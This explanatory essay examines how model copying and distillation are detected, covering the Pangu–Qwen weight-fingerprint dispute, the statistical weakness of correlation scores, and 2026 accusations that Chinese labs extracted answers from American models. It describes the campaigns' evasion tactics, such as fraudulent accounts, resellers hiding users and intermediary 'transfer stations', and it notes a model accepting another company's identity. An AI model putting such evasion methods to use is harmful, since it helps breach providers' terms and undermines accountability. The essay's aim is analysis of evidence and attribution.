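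It is hard to say how unlikely a score of 0.927 is between unrelated models. Any two curves that rise steadily correlate strongly. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. A tester can shuffle hidden units to see how often chance gives the same result, but can't do this with layers because their order is fixed. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods may be enough to produce a score not far below Pangu's.

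Part of the paper's argument is circular. Huawei had reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues present the match with Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives that much training. The match proves this only if Huawei started from Qwen, which was the point in dispute.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The choice of chip is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can continue training another model on any chip.

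Critics had also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports Huawei's reply that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had licensed and marked all such components. That is a reasonable answer about the code, because developers often reuse the program that runs a model and train their own weights.

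HonestAGI's page then disappeared from GitHub. A copy re-uploaded by sweetsky123 in *LLM-Fingerprint* adds further comparisons. Pangu uses extra values called biases in its Q, K and V calculations, as Qwen did up to version 2.5, though most other open models had dropped them. The patterns in the two models' biases were also very similar. The page says that one or two such overlaps can be coincidence but argues that there were too many here. It also mentions messages confirming the accusation from people who claimed to be on Huawei's team, though HonestAGI could not verify who they were. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes a press report of a similar claim by a former employee.

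According to zhangxinyue, some commenters doubted that the method, which relies on standard deviations, could prove copying. Zhang and Goldstein later included it in a comparison on LeaFBench, a benchmark for such tests, and it classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly. When they set it to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it found 99.2 percent of the related ones.

So the fingerprint usually works, but a 1 percent error rate is still high for a public accusation when the accuser may have found the match by comparing many models. If twelve models were all unrelated, testing all 66 pairs at that error rate would produce at least one false match about half the time.

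The additional similarities make a shared origin more plausible than the score alone does, but they aren't independent, since two models with the same design and similar training could resemble each other in several of these ways at once. Both companies had published their weights, so outsiders could run a test with a proper p-value on the two files instead of relying on the correlation. The result would be much better evidence than HonestAGI's curves or Huawei's denial.

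### Why distillation is the hard case

A distilled model learns from another model's answers but does not start from that model's weights, so its hidden units have their own order. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent, and their tests should report no match. That result is correct for the weights, but it does not help a company that wants to know whether a competitor trained on its product's answers.

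Tests that compare models' answers may detect a similarity but can't easily show its cause. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that many models of different origin give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. A model that calls itself by another company's name is also weak evidence. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which in one conversation went along with the idea that it was Anthropic's Claude. The post suggests several possible causes. For example, almost all early models called themselves ChatGPT because they had little other information about what an AI assistant was.

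A watermark in the original model's text could help, since a model trained on that text can learn to produce the same watermark. But research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning weakens the learned watermark.

The accusations of 2026 therefore rest mainly on records of who used the original models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique that AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objected to competitors using the technique in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

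In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic had already agreed that the practice is industry-wide, and this does not rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts.

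That September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers that hide the user's details and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

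Access records can show that somebody asked a model millions of questions. To prove distillation, the accuser also has to connect the accounts to a company and the answers to the training of a particular model. Connecting the accounts to a company is difficult when requests pass through intermediaries. A company can also avoid asking questions itself by buying other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct requests. To show that the answers were used in training, outsiders would need the accused developer's training data.

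The volume of answers does not show how much they contributed. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu. But a developer can fine-tune a model on far fewer than 16 billion tokens, so the answers could have had a large effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole.

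Copying and distillation can also occur in the same line of models. Suppose the accusations against Moonshot are true and it trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's answers. Cursor then built Composer 2 from Kimi's weights. An investigator with the weights of all three models could show that Composer 2 descends from Kimi, but the same test would find no connection between either of them and Claude.
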